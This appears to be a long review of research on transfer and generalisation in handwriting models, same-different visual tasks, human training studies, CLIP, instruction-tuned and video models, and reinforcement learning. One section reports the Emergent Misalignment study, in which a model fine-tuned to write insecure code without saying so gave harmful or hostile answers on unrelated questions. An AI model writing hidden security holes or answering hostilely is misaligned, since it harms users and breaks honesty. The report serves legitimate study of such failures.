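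Liang and colleagues used five datasets: handwritten digits, digits mixed with letters, cursive Japanese characters, doodles and Omniglot. They trained DooD on each one and tested it on all five without further training. They measured how much probability the model assigned to new images and whether it could rebuild them stroke by stroke. The baseline was AIR, a neural model that also assembles an image from parts but produces each part with a general-purpose network, whereas DooD draws it as a curve. DooD did better than AIR both on new datasets and on the dataset it had trained on.

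Two altered versions of DooD suggest why. One replaced the explicit curves with a neural network. Its strokes became blurry or went missing, and a version trained on digits redrew one Omniglot character as a 9. The other had no access to its own canvas and always used all six strokes, however simple the image.

DooD still made mistakes that came from its training data. Digits rarely have two separate strokes close together, so a DooD model trained on digits sometimes drew one horizontal bar across a pair of upright lines. Transfer was worst from the digits, which lack variety, and from Omniglot, whose strokes hardly vary in thickness.

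In a separate test, Liang and colleagues applied DooD to Omniglot's recognition task, where it was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for AIR and 5% for random guessing. AIR is a weak baseline, though. The prototypical network was right 86.3% of the time on the same task (a 13.7% error rate), although it had the advantage of training with class labels. DooD's result shows that explicit strokes help a model that learns from unlabelled images, but not that stroke models recognise characters better than ordinary networks do.

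These experiments also change either the dataset or the task, but not both. DooD is tested on reconstructing images from new datasets, the task it was trained on, and on new tasks within Omniglot. A test of strong transfer would change both, for example by training DooD on doodles and then testing whether it can recognise Omniglot characters from one example.

### Are the strokes cheating?

An obvious objection to all three models is that their designers supplied the most important idea. A network trained on pixels has to learn that characters consist of strokes, while BPL, GNS and DooD have that structure built in. Their success might therefore reflect their designers' understanding of handwriting more than it shows how a machine could acquire a concept.

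Lake and colleagues reply that people don't learn from scratch either. They intended the challenge to allow models whatever assumptions people bring to handwriting, plus a small amount of training. They concede that BPL's assumptions are controversial, but argue that nothing else has worked with so little background experience. Feinman and Lake add that people have strong prior knowledge of handwriting in both mind and body, and that more generic networks may suit concepts whose origins are less clear.

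This is a good answer to the charge of cheating, but the models are still narrow. A model that describes everything as pen strokes cannot represent a dog's fur or the distance to a lorry. Feinman and Lake outlined a version for three-dimensional objects but did not test it.

Later work has not removed the trade-off. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* responds to the objection by starting with no training alphabets and no stroke data. It models each character as a set of overlapping blobs and uses that model both to classify and to generate. This assumes less than a stroke model does, but it is still an assumption about the form of a drawing. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) surveys program-like models of many kinds of concept, including patterns such as ABA and instructions that a robot can take from a schematic drawing. It defends designing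 each model for one class of concepts, on the grounds that a search over all possible programs would never end. If that is right, today's program-like models are flexible within one domain because they give up breadth.

### Same or different

Handwriting tasks test many uses of one kind of concept, while the same-different task tests one very general concept on many kinds of object. The learner sees an image with two objects and says whether they are the same. Sameness doesn't depend on any particular appearance, so a learner who has the concept should be able to apply it to shapes they have never seen.

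Early convolutional networks struggled to learn the task. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed that this was partly due to the networks' size and training. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 28,000 images learned to compare randomly generated outlines with high accuracy. However, the test images came from the same generator as the training images.

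Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, trained such networks on the same outlines and tested them on nine other kinds of shape. They scored the networks by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. The networks scored above 0.9 on new outlines like those in training, and they also did well on polygons drawn with the same thin black line. On filled shapes, coloured lines, arrows, and pairs of bent lines that mirror each other, the main ResNet-50 scored 0.7 or below. The networks did better when trained on all but one kind of shape and tested on the one left out, but every network still did poorly on the bent lines.

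Two lines of work then produced networks that generalise much better. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained as part of CLIP. They used random outlines ("squiggles"), Omniglot characters, shapes with colour and texture, and photographs of objects. The table gives accuracy on pairs of new objects, where guessing scores 50%.

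| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The network generalised from squiggles to everything else, but not from photographs to squiggles. Tartaglini and colleagues explained the difference with a further test, using pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. A network fine-tuned on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as the same, compared with 2% for one fine-tuned on plain grey silhouettes. When colour and texture are enough to get the training answers right, the network doesn't need to compare shapes. Squiggles have neither, so the network has to learn to compare outlines.

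The fine-tuned transformers were also tested on computer-rendered pairs of solid objects on a table. The objects were turned at different angles, so even two identical objects differed pixel by pixel. With no further training, accuracy was between 80% and 90%. However, one of the five training runs on squiggles generalised much worse than the others.

Tartaglini and colleagues also report a result that bears more directly on strong transfer. Linear probes on the frozen CLIP encoder reached 80% to 100% accuracy on the four kinds of object. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, while the probes used its representation to compare two outlines or characters. Both the task and the images were very different from those in CLIP's training. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the variety or number of CLIP's training images may explain the result, as may captions containing words such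 as "same" and "two of".

The other line of work changed the training method. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used small convolutional networks and MAML, one of the meta-learning methods in the earlier few-shot comparisons. Ordinary training looks for weights that do well on all the tasks at once. MAML looks for starting weights θ that do well after a short bout of practice on each task t. It minimises

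Σ L_t(φ_t), where φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ),

so φ_t is what the weights become after one training step of size α on that task's loss L_t. Each "task" here was the same-different question with one kind of shape.

Networks with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly scored about 50% after ordinary training. With MAML and the same images, the six-layer network was almost perfect. Gupta and colleagues then left one kind of shape out of training at a time and tested on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on seven of the ten kinds, and lower but still above chance on arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes. Each round of MAML starts with four to ten labelled examples to train on, so the network probably had a few examples of the new shapes. Puebla and Bowers's networks had none, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

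### Harder versions of the same question

These successes haven't settled the matter. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) tested networks with built-in mechanisms for attending to separate objects or storing them in memory. None generalised across all the kinds of shape they tested. In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024), they trained the CLIP transformer on outlines and tested it on 13 other kinds of shape, where it averaged 72.7%. They say earlier tests of this network had left out four of the hardest kinds.

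They also used three other tasks, two of them from earlier research on primates:

- **Match-to-sample** asks which of two shapes matches a third.
- **Second-order same-different**, which Puebla and Bowers designed themselves, asks whether two pairs show the same relation.
- **Relational match-to-sample** asks which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third pair.

Fewer species pass same-different tasks than match-to-sample tasks, and fewer still pass relational match-to-sample tasks. Children pass the three tasks in the same order as they get older. The table gives the average accuracy of three networks on the 13 new kinds of shape. GAMR is a network that moves its attention around the image and stores what it finds.

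| Task | ResNet-50 | CLIP transformer | GAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-to-sample | 65.1% | 72.2% | 81.2% |
| Same-different | 68.9% | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Second-order same-different | 66.3% | 71.8% | 72.3% |
| Relational match-to-sample | 62.6% | 70.7% | 69.2% |

All three networks had learned each task well on the original outlines, so the drops in score come from the change of shape. The CLIP transformer's scores hardly fell on the harder tasks, but they were not high on the easier ones either.

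A network's average could be low because it lacks a general notion of sameness, or because it has one but misses small differences between objects. In some of the 13 sets, the two objects differ only in the corner at which two squares touch, or in whether a small circle sits above or below a large one. A person might also miss such differences at a glance, so testing people on the same images, shown briefly, would help to separate the two explanations.

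Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested four network designs on simplified versions of the matrix puzzles used in intelligence tests, with rules such as "the colour stays constant". The Scattering Compositional Learner generalised best and also behaved most like people.

### How broadly people transfer

Psychologists have tested how well people generalise for more than a century, often with disappointing results, yet comparisons like these usually assume that people generalise easily. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) recount one such test in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people extensively to judge the areas of rectangles, but the participants got no better at judging the areas of other shapes. Moving from rectangles to other shapes is a very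 small change, closer to standard transfer than to strong transfer.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied analogy in 1980 with a problem about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue on the way, and a weaker one would do nothing. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups down different roads.

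In one of their experiments, only about a fifth of the participants found the solution without a hint, but about nine in ten found it when told that the story might help. Most people had therefore learned what they needed from the story but didn't think to use it. Dekker and colleagues say that in the older studies generally, apparent transfer is hard to separate from the effect of hints and implicit instructions.

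*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites some researchers who find hardly any evidence of transfer in people and others who find it everywhere. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), attribute this disagreement to a failure to specify what changes between learning and use. Three of the nine dimensions in their taxonomy describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill, the way of measuring improvement, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six describe the context: the subject, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether others are involved, and the form of the task, such as speaking or writing.

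A pupil who learns ratios in a maths lesson and uses them months later to compare prices in a shop has changed the place, the time and the purpose, and arguably the subject. A pupil who uses them in a physics test the next morning has changed the subject and little else. Both might loosely count as "far transfer", but Barnett and Ceci argue that averaging effects across such cases is misguided. The same complaint applies to the grid of tasks and datasets, which has only two dimensions.

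### Training the mind in general

The most thorough evidence on far transfer comes from programmes that train working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a few seconds. If this training strengthened a general ability, people should also do better at reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a meta-analysis of 87 training studies. The meta-analysis measures the benefit of training with Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the trained and control groups divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.8 means the average trained person scores higher than about 79% of the control group.

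| What the test measures | Hedges' g | Average trained person is ahead of |
|---|---|---|
| The trained task or one very like it | about 0.8 | 79% of controls |
| Other working-memory tasks | about 0.3 | 62% of controls |
| Reasoning, verbal ability, reading, arithmetic | below 0.1 | at most 54% of controls |

*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which combines six earlier meta-analyses, also found a small benefit for working memory itself. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) analysed working-memory training along with chess and music lessons for children. The apparent benefits for other skills were small to moderate, and smaller in better-designed studies, such as those with an active control group.

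In cognitive training studies, an active control group spends the same time on some other engaging activity, while a passive one carries on as usual. Without an active group, a benefit might come from attention, motivation or the expectation of improving rather than the training itself. The choice of control group matters much as the training time of a from-scratch network does in tests of pretraining. A meta-analysis by Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of control group, but in *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala attribute that finding to faulty methods, such as the way Au and colleagues combined overlapping analyses.

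These results don't show that early learning fails to transfer, because the participants in a typical study had already used their memories for years before they received about ten hours of training. They resemble a pretrained network given a short extra stage of training on an unrelated task. Such a stage also mostly failed to help in the experiments of Mensink and colleagues.

### Using a concept and transferring a skill

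The evidence for human flexibility is much better for what people can do with a concept they have just learned. *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* showed participants a single unfamiliar shape, asked them to draw new objects of the same category, and discouraged copying. Seventeen people each drew 12 variations on each of eight shapes, producing 1,632 drawings.

The drawings were variations rather than copies. When other participants were asked which of two shapes looked more like a copy of the original, they chose a deliberate copy over a variation 95% of the time. Another group sorted the variations into the eight original categories with 86% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was 79% even for the variations least like their originals. The people drawing had evidently worked out from one example what could change and what had to stay the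 same, and the people sorting generally agreed with them.

Omniglot also tests this kind of flexibility. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) reviews similar results for unfamiliar three-dimensional objects. People learned these objects from one or a few examples and recognised them despite changes such as blur.

When researchers say that a model should transfer as people do, the evidence supports the comparison for the flexible use of a concept, but mostly not for a trained skill that spreads to unrelated tasks. A person who has seen one new character can redraw it, but practising characters for a month would probably not improve their chess. Someone who expects a network trained to name objects to judge distances may be expecting something that ordinary training doesn't give people either, though people have usually learned to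 judge distance separately.

How flexibly people use what they have learned depends on how they learned it. Dekker and colleagues had participants drag a figure to a place on a screen in response to a coloured shape. In one version, either colour or shape determined the horizontal position, and the other determined the vertical position. Participants learned nine of the 25 combinations with feedback, then had to place the other 16, which they could do only by combining what they knew about colour with what they knew about shape.

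When the nine examples covered every shape in one colour and every colour of one shape, about three-quarters of participants generalised. When the examples lay along the diagonals, so that colour and shape changed together, 21 of 61 did. Standard neural networks showed the opposite pattern, with none of 63 generalising from the first arrangement and 24 of 61 from the second. Dekker and colleagues then added a second set of weights that switched some connections off, and the altered networks did better with the first arrangement, as people had.

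### Making the comparison fair

Many disagreements about how people and models compare come from differences in what each learner had available. This can happen even when the task looks the same for both, as in Omniglot's recognition task.

| | People | BPL | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience | Years of seeing, reading and drawing | 964 characters with recorded strokes | 964 characters as labelled images |
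| Built-in assumptions | Unknown | Strokes and ways to join them | None specific to handwriting |
| How it gets the task | An explanation | A formula for the score | Thousands of practice rounds |
| New character | One image | One image | One image |

Only the last row is equal. "One-shot learning" describes that row and leaves out the rest, where the differences are very large.

Prior experience is the hardest condition to match between models and people. Funke and colleagues point out that adults who solve a same-different puzzle after a few examples have a lifetime of visual experience, so their speed doesn't show that the relation is easy to learn. The same caution applies to pretrained networks. CLIP's transformer generalised well after training on 400 million images, but the same design trained from scratch on 6,400 same-different images scored within about five percentage points of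 chance on half of the tests. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples, though they too have months of visual experience. Since networks can't be given a person's experience, the practical approach is to vary what they are trained on beforehand and report each result, as Lake and colleagues did with 30 alphabets and with five.

Instructions can affect performance as much as learning does. Many more of Gick and Holyoak's participants solved the problem when told that the story was relevant. People in experiments are usually told the task, while a classifier has to infer it from labels, so a fair comparison gives both the instruction or gives both only examples. Giving both the instruction became practical with models that accept a task described in words.

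The number of examples should include practice trials and any labelled images used to adapt the model or choose its settings. By that count, Gupta and colleagues' test of meta-learned networks differed from Puebla and Bowers' test of ResNets, even though both required judgements about unfamiliar shapes.

People and networks can also reach equal scores by different methods. In another experiment, Funke and colleagues tested whether people and a ResNet-50 could tell if an image contained a closed outline among distracting open lines. People were right 88.4% of the time and the network 99.95%. The network's accuracy fell to near chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, while people did as well with white lines as with black ones. A network given only small patches of the image still reached almost 90%, because in these images a short line with a loose end was enough to identify an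 open outline. High accuracy on the original images therefore didn't require a concept of closure. A comparison with people should include altered images from the start.

The rules for excluding results should also be the same for people and models. Dekker and colleagues based their main analysis of the first experiment on the 235 of 304 participants who had learned the training examples well enough. This is reasonable for testing whether people who have learned something can generalise it, but a matching analysis of networks should then exclude failed training runs.

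## Models that accept a new task from a description

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fitted a readout to labelled examples of the target task. Many models now take the task as part of their input instead. A user can describe it in words, show a few solved examples, or supply an image for the model to work from. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can use only what it learned earlier and what the prompt contains.

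### What changes in the test

A poor score can also mean that the description failed to bring out an answer the model represents. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, ten phrasings of the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One phrasing scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of 53.0%, roughly what guessing would score. A score from a single prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Picking the best prompt by its score would use the target labels, so Sanh and colleagues report the median over all their prompts.

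The controls change too. The model is not trained on the target task, so there is no from-scratch network to compare it with. The tester can instead compare it with simple rules, such as copying the input, and with a similar model fine-tuned on the target labels.

It also becomes hard to say that a model was trained on one task. OpenAI trained CLIP only to match pictures with their captions, but captions mention breeds, places, actions and sometimes numbers, so the matching task includes parts of many other tasks. A language model learns to predict the next word, but Sanh and colleagues point out that some websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, which is the same data an engineer would use to train a question-answering model.

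The term "unseen" has the same problem. The searches for copies described earlier can't rule out thousands of similar questions in the training data. Anyone who claims that a task was unseen has to specify the stage of training, and whether the developers kept only the test items out of the training data or the whole kind of task.

### How CLIP turns words into a readout

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together. Each training step took 32,768 image-text pairs and compared every image with every text. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the roughly one billion false ones. To classify a photograph x, CLIP reuses this comparison:

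1. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a heron".
2. The text encoder turns the phrase for class k into a list of numbers tₖ, scaled to length 1.
3. The image encoder turns the photograph into a list r(x), also scaled to length 1.
4. The probability of class k is exp(s·r(x)·tₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s·r(x)·tⱼ), where s is a number learned in training, with a ceiling of 100.

If s is 100 and the photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "heron" and 0.25 to "stork", the difference of 0.03 becomes 3 in the exponent. "Heron" is then about 20 times as likely as "stork".

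This is a linear readout like the W·r(x) + b of an ImageNet network, with b set to zero, but the text encoder computes the rows of W from the class names, so they don't have to be fitted. Accuracy still depends on the phrasing. Putting "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 phrasings raised it by another 3.5.

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of its labelled examples. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million of them. An earlier attempt at the same zero-shot test reached 11.5%. On 16 of 27 datasets, CLIP using phrases describing the classes beat a linear classifier fitted to ResNet-50's features.

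Most of those tasks involve identifying what a picture shows, so the wins are mainly evidence of cross-dataset transfer. CLIP did badly on two of the clearest strong-transfer tests in the set: counting objects in computer-generated scenes and judging the distance to the nearest car in driving frames. Radford and colleagues say its performance on the distance task can be close to random.

CLIP's weakness could come from its image features or from the phrases used to describe the classes. On most datasets, a linear readout fitted to the features with all the labels scored 10 to 25 points higher than the phrases did, so the features held information that the phrases missed. To match the phrases, a linear readout needed anywhere from less than one labelled example per class to about 184, depending on the dataset, with a median of 5.4.

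CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images like MNIST's. They conclude that CLIP does little about brittle generalisation and depends on a training set so varied that all data will be "effectively in-distribution". They call this assumption naive. They also checked scores on full validation sets throughout development, so the labels in those sets influenced their design choices even though CLIP's weights were never trained on them.

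### Language models tuned on instructions

Instruction tuning lets a language model accept a new task from a description, roughly as training on captions did for CLIP. Developers take a model that predicts text and train it further on many existing datasets, each rewritten as instructions with answers, then test it on kinds of task they left out. Three studies established this approach. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, Sanh and colleagues built T0, and *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced Tk-Instruct.

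| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Task collection | 62 datasets in 12 clusters | 62 datasets in 12 kinds of task | 1,616 tasks of 76 types |
| Held out | One cluster at a time | Four kinds of task | 12 types, including 119 English tasks |
| Compared with | GPT-3 (175 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | InstructGPT (175 billion) |
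| Result | Better on 20 of 25 datasets | As good or better on 9 of 11 | 62.0 against 52.1 |

(The last result is an overlap score between the model's answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 100. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.)

The three teams were strict about what counted as "unseen". Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. When they tested whether one sentence follows from another, they also removed paraphrase tasks from the tuning data because the two kinds of task are similar. Wang and colleagues removed every training task built from the same dataset as a test task, even if it asked a different question. Both the question and the data were therefore new to the tuning stage, as strong transfer requires. The original model may still have seen them, because it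 had already trained on a large part of the web. Sanh and colleagues checked that their held-out test data had not leaked into that earlier training, but the check did not cover every text that resembles the test data.

FLAN's 20 wins also use, for each dataset, the phrasing that did best on separate labelled examples, so that comparison isn't strictly zero-shot.

Training on more varied tasks helped more than training on more examples of each task. FLAN's scores on held-out clusters rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of tuning clusters from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off. Tk-Instruct gained about the same amount each time the number of training tasks grew by a constant factor, but using more than 64 examples per task added almost nothing. This fits the earlier argument that varied source tasks make a representation more reusable.

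The studies disagree about whether instruction tuning helps small models. It made FLAN's versions with eight billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, and Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the tuning tasks used up their capacity. Sanh and colleagues found gains in a model with three billion parameters. They point to their model's different pretraining and their more varied prompts as possible reasons for the difference.

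Wang and colleagues also tested how well the models had learned to follow task descriptions in general. A model tuned on pairs of solved examples scored 49.3 when the prompt contained two examples, but 22.4 when it contained only a written definition of the task. A model tuned on both definitions and examples worked with either. T0 scored 32.3 on their 119 tasks, barely above the 30.2 of an untuned model of the same size, probably because the instructions for these tasks were longer than T0's and written in a different style. A model fine-tuned on labelled examples of the test tasks reached 74.3, well above Tk-Instruct.

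### Vision tasks from video generators

By 2025 a similar result had appeared in video generation models. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and read the answer off the video. To segment an image, for example, they asked for each object to take on a flat colour while the background turned green. They tried 62 tasks informally and measured performance on seven.

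Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing edges, against 0.90 for the best specialist model. At segmentation it scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana and below a specialist model. It solved 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which was released a few months earlier. These figures are for the best of ten attempts, and the segmentation score also uses the best frame in each video, which a user couldn't identify without knowing the answer. On visual analogies, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but did worse than guessing on rotations and reflections.

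A language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo receives it, so some answers may come from the language model. Wiedemer and colleagues think this happened with Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google language model, couldn't reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles and robot-navigation task from the image alone.

Prompt wording mattered even more than it had for CLIP. On the symmetry puzzles, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. Segmentation worked better with a green background than a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because the model was drawing on the common use of green screens in video.

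Later generators also accept solved examples. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 on eight tasks, with up to five examples in the prompt. A single example greatly reduced error when the difficulty was the answer format, such as which colours stand for which surface directions. Gains on reasoning tasks were smaller and less consistent, and extra examples sometimes made results worse because the models blended elements from several of them. Both models still perform worse than specialist systems.

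Video generators may also handle tasks on medical images. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) describes earlier work in which they outlined organs in CT scans and predicted later scans in a sequence.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning allows a more controlled test because the developer adds a known course of training to a model that already works. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the answers.

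Transfer between closely related tasks looks dependable. *REASONING GYM (2025)* reports that a three-billion-parameter model improved on new tasks within the category it had trained on, with gains ranging from 6.3% in arithmetic to 11.7% in algebra.

Results conflict on transfer to more distant tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others? (2025)* found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse, while *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping (2026)* reports that mathematics training helped both general reasoning and coding in two small models. The first study also found that training on code helped an instruction-tuned model on most other benchmarks, but a model without instruction tuning learned a rigid format that made its answers to other questions hard to extract. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective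 (2025)* found that mathematics, code and science gained most from training in other domains, mainly on easier tasks, and attributes the gains to knowledge the model already had.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting model can determine whether training on one task improves or worsens performance on others. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a planning task called BoxNet, for example, Qwen's success rate on a single try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

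Their explanation is that training changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. In their simplified theory, training on one subject keeps a set S of strategies and drops the rest, without changing the relative odds of those it keeps. If M is the set of strategies that work on the new task, the chance of choosing one of them becomes

P(S ∩ M) / P(S),

where P is the original model's probability. Suppose the original model uses strategies A, B and C on a new task with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and only A works. If mathematics training keeps A and B, the chance of success doubles, from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If it keeps B and C, the chance falls to zero.

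Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, sampling 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been rare in the original model rather than new, and 16 samples are too few to tell.

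The theory predicts that transfer should depend on shared strategies. *Breaking Barriers (2025)* measured something close to this, the difference in the mix of reasoning steps between domains. On a scale where 0 means the same mix, mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-heavy questions by 0.29, and code and knowledge-heavy questions by 0.69. A similar mix isn't sufficient for transfer, though, because mathematics training often made coding worse.

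### When narrow training spreads harm

Training on a narrow task can also cause unwanted behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Since the code was the same, the model probably generalised something about the assistant's conduct.

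Both the task and the data changed, so in the grid's terms this is an unwelcome case of strong transfer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, and examines what determines it. Fine-tuning shifted the network's activations in similar directions on the training and evaluation prompts. Activations recorded before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards. The outcome thus depended on the model's existing representation as well as on the new data, much as it did with Qwen and Gemma.

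Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. A developer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose therefore needs to test it on unrelated tasks too, for harm as well as lost accuracy.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models with broad abilities still fail on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, for example how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with a first version and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times.

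The main score for a family of four question versions is the chance that a model gets every version right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If a model answers a version correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six tries, picked at random, are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. The family's score is the product of these chances over its four versions. A model that gets one version right five times out of six and the others every time has answered 96% of its tries correctly, but its score for that family is only 33%, because C(5,4)/C(6,4) is 5/15.

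| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, mathematics and algorithms | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the stricter score. If their errors had been random, 97% accuracy per try would have given a stricter score of about 61% over 16 tries. The actual score is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions, often the same ones for different models. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

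A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% to visual perception. The two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Position and counting had also been hard for ImageNet encoders in 2019, and counting for CLIP in 2021. Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 on vision.

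People showed the opposite pattern. Across 315 candidate questions, they were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%). *HumanSightBench (2026)* also found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 perception questions chosen to be easy for people.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, so the scores describe known weaknesses rather than everyday use. Individuals were right 90.8% of the time on the first versions that made it into the final set. Each person had one attempt and answered no variants, so the study doesn't show whether people would be more consistent than the best models.

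### General representations or wide coverage

One explanation for these results is that broad training gives a model general representations. On this view, matching captions or predicting video across the whole web requires the model to represent shape, position, motion and meaning, and a description then selects what the new task needs. The other explanation is that the training data are so broad that they include something close to almost every task, and performance drops where similar examples are scarce. Both can explain why tuning on more kinds of task helps, since extra tasks could improve the representation or fill gaps in the data.

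*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity? (2023)* tested whether CLIP relies on near matches between its training and test images. It removed the training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do, then trained new models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet-trained models with comparable scores, so near matches don't explain CLIP's success. The tests were variations on ImageNet, so the result supports transfer across datasets but doesn't show transfer to new kinds of task.

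Inventing a task goes further, and is the strongest test available when the training data are secret. Hochlehnert and colleagues made up a rule that scrambles an image's colours:

new red = 255 − old blue, new green = old green, new blue = (old red + 128) mod 256.

Under the rule, a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 becomes red 205, green 100 and blue 72. The prompt always stated the rule in words. With no examples, Omni 1.1 did no better than leaving the image unchanged. With one example, its error on still images fell in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and four examples reduced it further in 28.

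This shows adaptation to a task that can't have been in the training data, but it is weaker evidence that the model worked out the rule. An example showing only a scrambled image helped nearly as much as one that also showed the original, so the model may mostly have learned what the output should look like. Hochlehnert and colleagues expect examples to help only within the range of what a model learned in pretraining.

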